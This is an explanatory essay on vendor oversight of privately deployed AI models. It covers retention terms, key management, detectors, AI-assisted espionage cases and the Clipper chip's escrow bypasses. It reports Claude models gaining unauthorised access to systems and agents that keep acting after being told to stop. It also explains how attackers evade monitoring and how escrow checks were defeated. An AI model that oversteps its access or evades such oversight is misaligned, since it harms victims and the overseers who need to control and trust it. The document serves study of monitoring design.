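# Should privately deployed frontier AI models keep a vendor oversight channel?

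## Private deployment and what a vendor can still see

A private deployment of an AI model is one in which the vendor, the company that developed the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, does not keep or cannot ordinarily read the model's inputs and outputs. The customer is an organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a ministry, whose staff, clients or software send requests to the model. Customers increasingly ask for private terms on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, because they want to use them for their most sensitive work.

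An oversight channel is any path by which the vendor, or software the vendor controls, can learn how a deployed model is used or act on that use. Vendors argue that they need one. OpenAI argues in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards or coordinates an operation across accounts. Anthropic reasons the same way, and in June 2026 it began to require 30 days of storage for its strongest models. Whether a private deployment should keep such a channel depends partly on the arrangement, because "private" covers very different ones in practice.

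### What customers have to protect

A lawyer's confidential advice to a client enjoys legal privilege, which means a court will not normally force either of them to disclose it. Sharing the advice with an outsider can forfeit that protection, so law firms track who holds copies. Banks hold undisclosed financial information, such as plans for an unannounced takeover. Trading on it can be a crime, and the bank has to control who sees it. Hospitals and insurers hold patient data, which in the United States falls under the health-privacy law HIPAA. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a careless disclosure can destroy the asset. Access to state secrets by anyone without clearance is a breach, whatever that person's intentions.

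These duties shape what customers ask of vendors. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks with more than 100 organisations, including the largest US banks. Many wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review anything suspicious, because strict rules govern who may see the material. Storing data with the vendor was itself a burden because it meant notifying clients, changing contracts and auditing another company. This account, from a product announcement full of buyers' endorsements, is good evidence of what large customers want but weaker evidence of what the law requires.

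Confidentiality does not always require deletion. Under the HIPAA terms in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a customer can send patient data to the model without a no-storage agreement, because encryption, access controls and audit logs may protect the data Anthropic retains.

### One request, five arrangements

Suppose an analyst at a bank pastes the draft terms of an unannounced merger into an AI assistant and asks it to list the risks.

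In the simplest case, the bank uses the vendor's own service on standard terms. The text travels over an encrypted connection to the vendor's servers, which decrypt it, run the model and return the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain the request, the answer and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text by type and can mark it as suspicious. Anthropic normally deletes text sent through its programming interface within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, text that its classifiers flag as a breach of its usage policy can stay for two years, and the classifiers' scores for seven. The vendor holds the text in readable form, and it can cut the bank off from the model by refusing its requests.

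Under zero data retention (ZDR), the same request goes to the same servers, but the vendor promises not to store the request or the answer after processing them. Detectors still check the text, and the promise has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. It may also hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's calculations for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work when a customer sends the same material again. The promise doesn't cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. Ordinarily, the merger terms are readable on the vendor's machines for about as long as the model takes to answer. The vendor has the same power to stop the model as before, because every request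 still passes through its servers.

The bank may instead rent the model from a cloud company that hosts it. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), each vendor's models run in accounts that the vendor cannot enter, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. AWS therefore holds the readable text. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days on most OpenAI models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days by default, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS does not pass the text to the vendor. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to answer questions about its use.

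Vendors can still set conditions for access to their models. Some require human review by AWS, according to AWS's *Data retention*, and Anthropic decides which customers may use its models on Bedrock without storage. If the bank has set its account to zero retention and calls a model that requires storage, AWS blocks the request.

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, either that company or the model's vendor may process the text. Anthropic offers two versions of Claude on Google Cloud, one in which Google processes the data and one in which Anthropic does. Anthropic also processes the data for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform. For the models that Microsoft hosts itself, Microsoft's own systems and staff analyse prompts for signs of abuse.

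Some customers run the model on an isolated, or "air-gapped", network. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes a system that needs no connection to any external network, and Google has made its Gemini models available on it. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on their own premises. Some military networks are also isolated. If the bank took this route, the merger terms would stay inside the isolated system for as long as the bank's rules allowed. Google sells the system as fully managed, so the bank would have to ask who employs the people with access to the machines. The vendor cannot remotely switch off an isolated system. It can withhold the next update or end the contract, but anything more requires someone on site.

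The last possibility is for the bank to download the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, if the vendor has published them. The bank then runs the model on its own machines and keeps or deletes the text as it likes. The vendor never receives the requests and cannot recall the copy, so only the bank can stop the model. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and AWS exempts both from the storage rule it applies to most other OpenAI models. AWS gives no reason for the exemption, but the rule would achieve little for these models because a customer who disliked it could run the same weights elsewhere.

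### Why the model needs readable text

In all of these arrangements, some machine holds the analyst's text in readable form while the model works. The model needs the text converted into numbers, which it combines with its weights through arithmetic, and the same arithmetic on input scrambled by ordinary encryption gives nonsense. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, but they add a great deal of computation to each operation, and ordinary commercial services do not run frontier models that way. The encrypted connection therefore protects the merger terms only in transit. They must be decrypted before the model can process them, and OpenAI lets customers choose whether that happens in the United States or in Europe.

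In end-to-end encrypted messaging, the sender's phone encrypts the message and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company in between forwards data it cannot read. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers cannot be in that position, because its machine is the recipient. When such a vendor calls its service private, it is usually promising not to keep the text or let its staff look at it. Enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, are an attempt to back those promises with hardware.

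The dispute over vendor oversight differs from earlier disputes over encrypted messages. To give investigators access, an encrypted messaging company has to create a way in that did not exist before. An AI vendor's software already has the text while it processes each request, and the argument is about what may happen to the text during and after processing.

### Encryption keys and what they hide

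An encryption key is a long string of random digits that a program uses to scramble data and, later, to restore it. Online services commonly encrypt what they store with keys of their own. That protects customers against a thief who steals the disks, but it does nothing to restrain the company that holds the keys. Many customers therefore ask for a customer-managed key, which stays in the customer's own key service. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* sets out how this works:

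1. The bank creates a master key in its key service. OpenAI never sees this key.
2. OpenAI generates a second key, the data key, and encrypts the stored text with it.
3. The bank's key service encrypts the data key with the master key, and OpenAI stores the result next to the text.
4. When OpenAI's software needs the text, it asks the bank's key service to decrypt the data key, and then uses the data key to decrypt the text.

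OpenAI's software can still read the text because the bank has given it permission to request decryption. Without that permission, the service could not use its own stored data. The bank gains the power to withdraw the permission. OpenAI holds decrypted data keys in memory and checks them against the bank's key service hourly, so a withdrawal typically takes effect within an hour. After that, OpenAI can no longer read the stored text, and neither can the bank if it has destroyed the master key.

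The bank also gains a record, since its cloud provider logs every operation the vendor performs with the key. But the record is coarse because, as Anthropic's *Access Transparency* warns, the company's systems keep keys in memory for short periods, so a person at Anthropic can read a text without adding an entry to the key log.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* also listed data that the customer's key does not cover: caches, data with a lifetime under 24 hours and anything written before the customer enabled the key. In rare cases, such as an investigation into severely harmful content, Anthropic re-encrypts particular text without using the customer's key and notifies the customer. Revoking the key then has no effect on that copy.

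OpenAI's newer monitoring system also relies on customer-held keys. OpenAI states that its personnel have no copy of the keys and so cannot read the content, but automated systems still process the content to look for misuse. The customer therefore has to decide which software to authorise and find a way to verify that it does only what the vendor describes.

### The parts of an oversight channel

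Now suppose a thief steals the analyst's login and uses the bank's account to prepare a cyberattack on another company, in small steps over two weeks.

A detector that checks each request separately may miss an attack spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The pattern is obvious in a record of the requests, but somebody has to keep that record and a detector has to search across it.

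When the detector finds something, it sends an alert, which can contain the whole conversation or almost nothing. In the system that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. A person then reviews the alert, because detectors make mistakes and can confuse a security team doing its job with a thief. If the suspicion holds up, the vendor acts on it. Microsoft, for example, emails the customer and usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem. It may suspend or terminate access if the abuse is severe, repeated or left unaddressed.

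The remaining part is a log of views by the vendor's employees. Anthropic offers eligible customers a log that shows, within two business days, which department opened a text and for which of a few published reasons, but not the employee's name. Automated processing is logged only if it leads Anthropic to preserve the text, so an empty log means that nobody at Anthropic has viewed the content, though software may have scanned all of it.

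Different organisations can hold these parts. Under Anthropic's newer safeguards for business customers, the bank can store the record in its own cloud account under its own keys and review the alerts itself, while Anthropic runs the detector. The bank then has to find staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes. A harder problem is that sending alerts only to the customer works well against a thief with a stolen login but poorly if the customer's own management is behind the misuse.

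### Seeing and acting

An oversight channel can let the vendor see how the model is used, or let it act on the model through updates, suspension or shutdown. A vendor can have either ability without the other. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor keeps very little information but can still act as before. For example, a filter can block a dangerous request immediately without anyone seeing the text. Conversely, an isolated system could export a monthly report of alerts to a vendor that cannot switch it off.

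Customers have reason to object to a vendor seeing how they use a model, which threatens confidentiality, and to a vendor acting on the model, which makes them dependent on the vendor. A bank may have built its payment checks around a model that the vendor can withdraw, and a government may worry about losing a model during a dispute with the company that made it. Keeping all data on the customer's premises doesn't remove this dependence if the vendor can still turn the model off.

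A vendor can also regain the ability to see some of a customer's text by changing the terms of service. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. A vendor can change the terms in this way for the bank that uses its service, but not for the bank that runs downloaded weights. If someone misuses the downloaded copy, the vendor has no way to find out or intervene.

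## What monitoring catches: the AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The case shows what a vendor can learn by examining how people use its model.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs software by itself. Human operators picked each target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It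 paused for human approval at a few points, such as before moving from searching to breaking in. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while an operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Most of the attempts to break in failed, but as many as four succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025).

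People still did the hardest part of the work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, explains in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the operators first had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks. They also had to check its output, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. Klein estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

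### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. In sworn testimony to Congress that December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company had detected it within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for suspicious use, including classifiers and YARA rules, which are text patterns that security teams write to recognise known malicious material. One of these systems raised an alarm, and Anthropic staff began investigating at once.

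During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after the group had broken into some victims' systems and taken data.

### What the records added

Much of the published account depends on stored records of the group's activity. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and investigators inferred from this that software was issuing them. (Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day.) Far more data went into the model than text came out, which indicated that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

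The records also helped show who was behind the campaign. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese public holiday, a pattern that investigators combined with technical evidence and the choice of targets. Investigators also found that the group had spread its work over many accounts, with separate copies of the model working on different targets. With that information, Anthropic could warn the targets and pass technical details to other AI companies.

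The disclosures don't establish whether Anthropic needed stored requests to notice the attack. This matters for private deployments because classifiers still run under zero data retention (ZDR), so a vendor might notice an attack without storing anything. Graham did not say which system raised the first alarm. Anthropic's report credits the sustained nature of the attack, which could mean that a detector compared requests over time, or that a detector checking requests one by one had thousands of chances to catch something. Investigators did need records to link the accounts and trace the targets afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence that storage helps an investigation than that a vendor must store requests to notice an attack.

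### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers complained that they could check very little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their systems for the same intruder. Beaumont added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but objected that outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had accelerated or how often people had to intervene.

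The Stack collected harsher reactions, including one from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The Stack also cited an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which described suspected China-linked hackers using language models and did include indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation and said that tracing cyberattacks is complex. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, calls the Chinese connection "likely", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

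Private sharing can help defenders, but it does not let the public test the vendor's account. Sworn testimony and the involvement of outside partners make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the campaign. However, the figure of 80 to 90 percent is the company's own estimate, which nobody outside can recalculate, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Its September 2026 threat report includes indicators for several newer cases, which answers part of the criticism for those cases but not for this campaign.

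### Extortion and stolen accounts

A few months before the espionage disclosure, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, amounts Claude suggested after analysing the victims' finances. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. As in the espionage case, this mainly benefited possible future victims.

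In 2026 attackers increasingly worked through other people's accounts. A customer's software identifies itself to the vendor with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group stole a victim's key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. All the keys in these cases came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

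When a thief uses a legitimate customer's account, the vendor sees the requests under that customer's name, mixed with ordinary work. A detector is more likely to flag those requests if it can compare them with the account's normal activity, which requires some record of past use. This is the strongest argument for monitoring honest customers, because it does not depend on suspecting them. Customers also have a reason to watch their own accounts, since a sudden change in activity might show up in their logs or on their bill.

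Vendors learn of misuse from outside tips as well as from monitoring. Anthropic identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The company then reviewed the operator's activity, removed the account and built detectors for similar behaviour.

### Why a single request can look harmless

An attacker and a network's own security team may both ask a model to list the services running on the network, check whether a password works, or find which database tables hold customer records. Their requests are often identical, so telling them apart requires context, such as who owns the network and what else the account has been doing. An account that examines one company's systems looks like a security consultant, but a group of connected accounts that examines 30 unrelated organisations in several countries is much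 less likely to have an innocent explanation.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) supports this reasoning. The study examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to a standard list of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. It stood out because it had connected the steps into an operation that ran largely by itself, which a detector that checks one step at a time is unlikely to recognise.

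In the same study, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may come from better detection. They studied only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, so their figures do not describe all misuse of Claude.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. Each day it would raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

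Before any alert, the odds that a given session is malicious are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by 950, which is the detection rate (95 percent) divided by the false-alarm rate (0.1 percent). That raises them to only about 1 to 105. To improve them much further, the vendor has to reduce the false alarms, because a detector that caught every malicious session would add only five true alerts to the same 10,000 false ones.

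Comparing sessions with each other is one way to do so. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001 percent and leaves the detection rate unchanged. The table shows the difference, assuming a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day.

| | Sessions checked singly | Sessions compared |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| True alerts per day | 95 | 95 |
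| False alerts per day | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 49% |
| Reviewers needed | about 210 | about 4 |

In the first case, the vendor would need a large staff who spent nearly all their time reading innocent customers' work and would probably start to dismiss alerts without much thought. In the second case, a small team could examine each alert properly. The vendor would still need that team, because half the alerts would be wrong and automatic suspensions would cut off innocent customers every day.

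The lower rate also makes it practical for customers to review their own alerts. A bank with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 100 false alarms a day from the first detector and about one from the second.

This improvement requires keeping more customer data. If the vendor compares sessions over 30 days, someone has to store about 300 million of them, almost all innocent. Fewer people read customers' text, but more of it is stored, and a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is based on this need for a record.

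The hundredfold improvement in this example is an assumption. Several weak clues add up to a strong one only if they are fairly independent. A security consultant who scans a network will usually also test passwords on it, so the second step adds little to the suspicion raised by the first. A sudden change in how an account behaves, or a list of targets with no common owner, is more informative. Vendors could settle how large the improvement is by publishing false-alarm rates measured with and without comparison across sessions.

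### Agents that act against their user's wishes

Vendors' second reason for looking across interactions is that an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task through many successive actions, can itself do something its user did not want. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. Each action might look acceptable to a detector without access to that instruction.

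Anthropic likewise cites "autonomous misbehavior" as a risk of its strongest models. On July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

Customers have less reason to resist this kind of monitoring, because a disobedient agent would harm them too. A customer that keeps its own records can often check for disobedience itself, because the same log normally contains both the instruction and the actions that violate it. The vendor can help by noticing when several customers have the same fault and correcting the model for all of them. It may need only a description of the fault, not the surrounding text. Neither company's announcement gives an example of cross-session monitoring catching a misbehaving agent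 at a private customer, so this reason for monitoring is still hypothetical.

### Attackers who use other models

An attacker can avoid a vendor's monitoring by downloading an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and running it privately. Critics raised the same objection in the 1990s to the Clipper chip, the US government's plan for encryption with built-in access. The Wall Street Journal noted that hackers often choose open-source AI tools because they are free and anyone can remove their restrictions.

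How much capability an attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. In December 2025, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that many existing models could soon carry out an attack like the espionage campaign. The software around the model has also become easier to obtain. The espionage group had to build its own, but according to Anthropic's September 2026 report, anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI that do much of the same work.

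In the same testimony, Graham argued that the espionage group had used an American model because it was the best available, and that this gave Anthropic the chance to catch it. If Chinese developers caught up, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Graham was arguing for limits on chip exports, but his reasoning also applies to oversight channels, which help against capable attackers only while monitored models offer something unmonitored ones lack.

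They still do for some attackers. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success. Others bought or stole access to Claude when they could have downloaded a model for free. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, offered another explanation for the espionage group's choice, telling CyberScoop that state hackers who wanted secrecy would probably have built their own system and suggesting that this group wanted the publicity.

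Brokers and unauthorised resellers also trade in stolen access to Claude. Vendors may be able to detect that traffic, but they cannot see what attackers do with open-weight models. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and AI mainly made the work faster and cheaper. Ordinary security measures against these methods therefore help protect potential victims whichever model the attacker uses.

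An oversight channel can therefore deny attackers undisturbed use of the newest models until open-weight models catch up. In the meantime, defenders can use the newest models to find and repair their own weaknesses. The case for monitoring a particular model weakens once attackers can download an equivalent.

### Misuse by private business customers

Public evidence does not show that private business accounts are a large source of misuse. Guru and colleagues report that 80 percent of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, but not how many belonged to businesses. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, but gives no number. In the stolen-key cases described above, the customers were victims. Anthropic has not said that the espionage group or the extortionist used accounts with private terms.

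The strongest models don't provide the missing evidence either. Anthropic's September 2026 report attributes only one case of misuse to its Fable and Mythos models, and that case was illicit distillation, the practice of training another model on a model's answers. The retention rule may have discouraged attackers, but it had been in force for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Anthropic credits other safeguards that make these models less useful for cyberattacks.

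The lack of evidence is hard to interpret, because a vendor that keeps no requests cannot search them for misuse afterwards. Private accounts would look clean in its statistics even if some were misused. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty without storing more text. It already keeps its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers, so it could publish how often the classifiers flag private accounts compared with ordinary ones. This would miss attacks that only show up across many sessions, but it would give a first estimate of how much misuse comes from the customers who object most to being monitored.

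## The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. It encrypted calls with a stronger cipher than most commercial products used, but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key and release it only under stated conditions. The chip sat inside equipment that the monitored person owned. A vendor's monitoring software would be in the same position if it ran on a customer's premises, so the ways researchers found to defeat Clipper are relevant to some private deployments of AI models.

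### AT&T's encrypting telephone

In 1992, AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. It encrypted calls at the push of a button if both people had one, so police who tapped the line would hear only noise. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published government cipher with a 56-bit key. FBI director William Sessions (1993) told the White House in a briefing, *Clipper Encryption*, that he expected AT&T to have built 10,000 of these devices by April 1993. Each cost about $1,000, half the price of the secure telephones the government was buying.

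The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers for the US government, had developed an alternative at the Justice Department's request. Its chip combined a secret 80-bit cipher called Skipjack with built-in access for investigators. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA drew up its plans hurriedly after learning of AT&T's telephone. But some of the work was older. John Podesta, the White House staff secretary, wrote in July 1993 that the government had awarded the contract for the chip's logic in late 1991. AT&T's product probably determined the timing of the proposal more than its content.

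AT&T agreed to replace DES with Clipper and recalled the original devices. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new ones. Sessions had proposed buying 9,000, mainly with assets seized from criminals.

Export law gave other manufacturers a reason to follow. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the law classed encryption products as munitions, and selling them abroad required a State Department licence. According to Blaze, the government made clear that it would not license encryption it could not break. Clipper offered a way to sell strong encryption abroad. Denning and Smid write in *Key Escrowing Today* that by September 1994 most foreign buyers could get escrowed products after an initial review. AT&T also made an exportable model without escrow, but a former AT&T employee writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper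 Chip)* that its 40-bit cipher was embarrassingly weak even for that key length.

The programme was formally voluntary. In the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the president directed the attorney general to ask manufacturers to install the chip. Podesta explained that private buyers had often adopted secure products first developed for the government, and officials hoped they would do so again.

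### One wiretap, step by step

Dorothy Denning reviewed the system for the government as an outside expert, and Miles Smid managed the programme. Their account therefore comes from insiders, but it is unusually detailed. Each chip contained a 32-bit chip number, an 80-bit unit key unique to that chip, and an 80-bit family key shared by all the chips.

Suppose the police are investigating a drug dealer who uses one of these telephones.

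1. The dealer's device and the device at the other end agree on a session key, a new 80-bit key for this call. Both use it to encrypt and decrypt.
2. The dealer's chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It adds its chip number and a checksum, a short value calculated from other data so that a recipient can detect changes. It then encrypts the whole package with the family key. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).
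3. The dealer's device transmits the LEAF. The receiving chip tests it and does not decrypt the call unless the LEAF passes.
4. The police obtain a court order and record the call. They have a special computer that contains the family key, so they can open the LEAF and read the chip number. The session key inside is still encrypted with the dealer's unit key.
5. The police send the chip number to two escrow agencies and certify that they have legal authority for the wiretap. A government attorney has to confirm this. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury.
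6. Officers from each agency bring its share of the unit key to the police on a floppy disk. The computer combines the two shares.
7. The unit key decrypts the session key, and the session key decrypts both sides of the conversation. The police can now decrypt earlier recordings from the wiretap and follow new calls almost live.
8. When the court order expires, the police erase the unit key and send both agencies a confirmation.

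The LEAF had this layout before the final encryption:

| Part | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Decrypts the call |
| Chip number | 32 bits | Tells the agencies which key to release |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test the LEAF |
| Total | 128 bits | |

The unit key never changed, so it could open any call the device had ever made or would make. One industry group objected to this when the government proposed the standard. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) gave NIST's reply, which was that it relied on administrative procedures to control the keys and could add technical limits to later chips. In the first version, an officer had to give the command to erase a key, and the agencies would notice a missing confirmation only afterwards. By mid-1994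 they had not released a key for a real investigation, so nobody knew how well these procedures would work.

### Why one share reveals nothing

The designers split each unit key with an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose a unit key has only four bits, 1011. The computer that programs the chip picks a random first share, say 0110, and calculates the second share from the two:

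| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First share | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second share | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Applying exclusive-or to the two shares gives 1011 again. A dishonest officer who sees only the first share, 0110, learns nothing about the key. The key would be 0000 if the other share were 0110, or 1111 if it were 1001. Each of the 16 possible keys corresponds to exactly one possible second share, and all 16 are equally likely because the computer chose at random. The same holds for an officer who sees only the second share.

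Cutting the 80-bit key in half would have been much weaker, because each agency would have known 40 bits and had only about a trillion keys to try. With exclusive-or, an agency that holds one share still has to try about a trillion trillion keys.

Splitting each key between two agencies protects against one dishonest agency or a thief who robs one of them. It offers no protection if the agencies cooperate in an abuse, and both belonged to the executive branch. The computer that programmed the chips also held both shares for a while. Officers from the two agencies therefore had to watch each programming session, erase the key data and lock the hard disks in a safe that neither agency could open alone.

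### Blaze's 65,536 guesses

Blaze asked how the Clipper chip made people send a usable LEAF, whereas most critics asked whether the government could be trusted with the keys. The NSA had given him a prototype of a related product, a plug-in computer card for encrypting email and files, and had agreed that he could publish what he found.

The weakness was in the receiving chip's checksum test. The chip had the session key, so it could test whether the checksum matched. But it didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't tell whether the 80 bits before the checksum contained the session key or random bits. Checking that required the escrow agencies' shares of the unit key. A matching checksum was the chip's only evidence that the police would be able to decrypt the call.

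A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes how Blaze generated random strings and tested each one on his own card until the card accepted one. Each test took 38 milliseconds, so the search would take about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards could do it in under 45 seconds. The recipient's equipment would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message as usual, while investigators who opened it would find a meaningless chip number and a useless key. Blaze built a file-encryption program that worked this way and, apart from the delay, behaved exactly like one that followed the rules.

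In *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, a mailing-list post, Ferguson (1994) shared NIST's technical fact sheet, which explains why the checksum was so short. Communications companies had opposed any checksum because an error on a noisy line could stop a legitimate call. They accepted one on condition that the LEAF did not exceed 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 of those. The designers had planned a 25-bit chip number but widened it to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum. A 25-bit chip number would have left 23 bits for the checksum, and Blaze's search would have taken nearly four days. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about five years.

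*Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (Frankel and Yung, 1995) describes a way for two cooperating people to avoid escrow without any guessing, so a longer checksum would not have solved the whole problem. Their devices derive a second key from the session key and make a valid LEAF for that second key. They send this decoy LEAF but encrypt the conversation with the session key. The recipient's device discards the decoy and gives its chip a valid LEAF made on the spot. Investigators see a normal LEAF with a genuine chip number, but the key they recover does not decrypt the conversation.

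Frankel and Yung also showed that someone could attach another person's LEAF to a message, and tested this on two real Clipper chips. A criminal could call an honest user, then reuse that call's key and LEAF in a conversation with an accomplice, so the police would ask the agencies for the honest user's key. Both tricks require equipment that exposes the session key and the LEAF outside the chip, so a buyer could not have carried them out on an unmodified AT&T telephone.

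### The government's reply

The government did not dispute Blaze's result. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the method did not let anyone read other people's messages and was too slow for telephone calls, as Blaze himself had written. Anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as another encryption product. The designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. NIST concluded that the chip had met its "basic design objective" of giving users strong security while keeping lawful wiretaps possible.

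Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone gave its user no way to test LEAFs and stopped waiting if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Production versions of the computer card would count false LEAFs and could lock after too many. Blaze had already considered such a limit and warned that an attacker could exploit it by injecting noise into a line until the victim's device locked. An NSA source privately told CyberWire Dispatch, in *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), that Blaze's paper was a major embarrassment for the programme.

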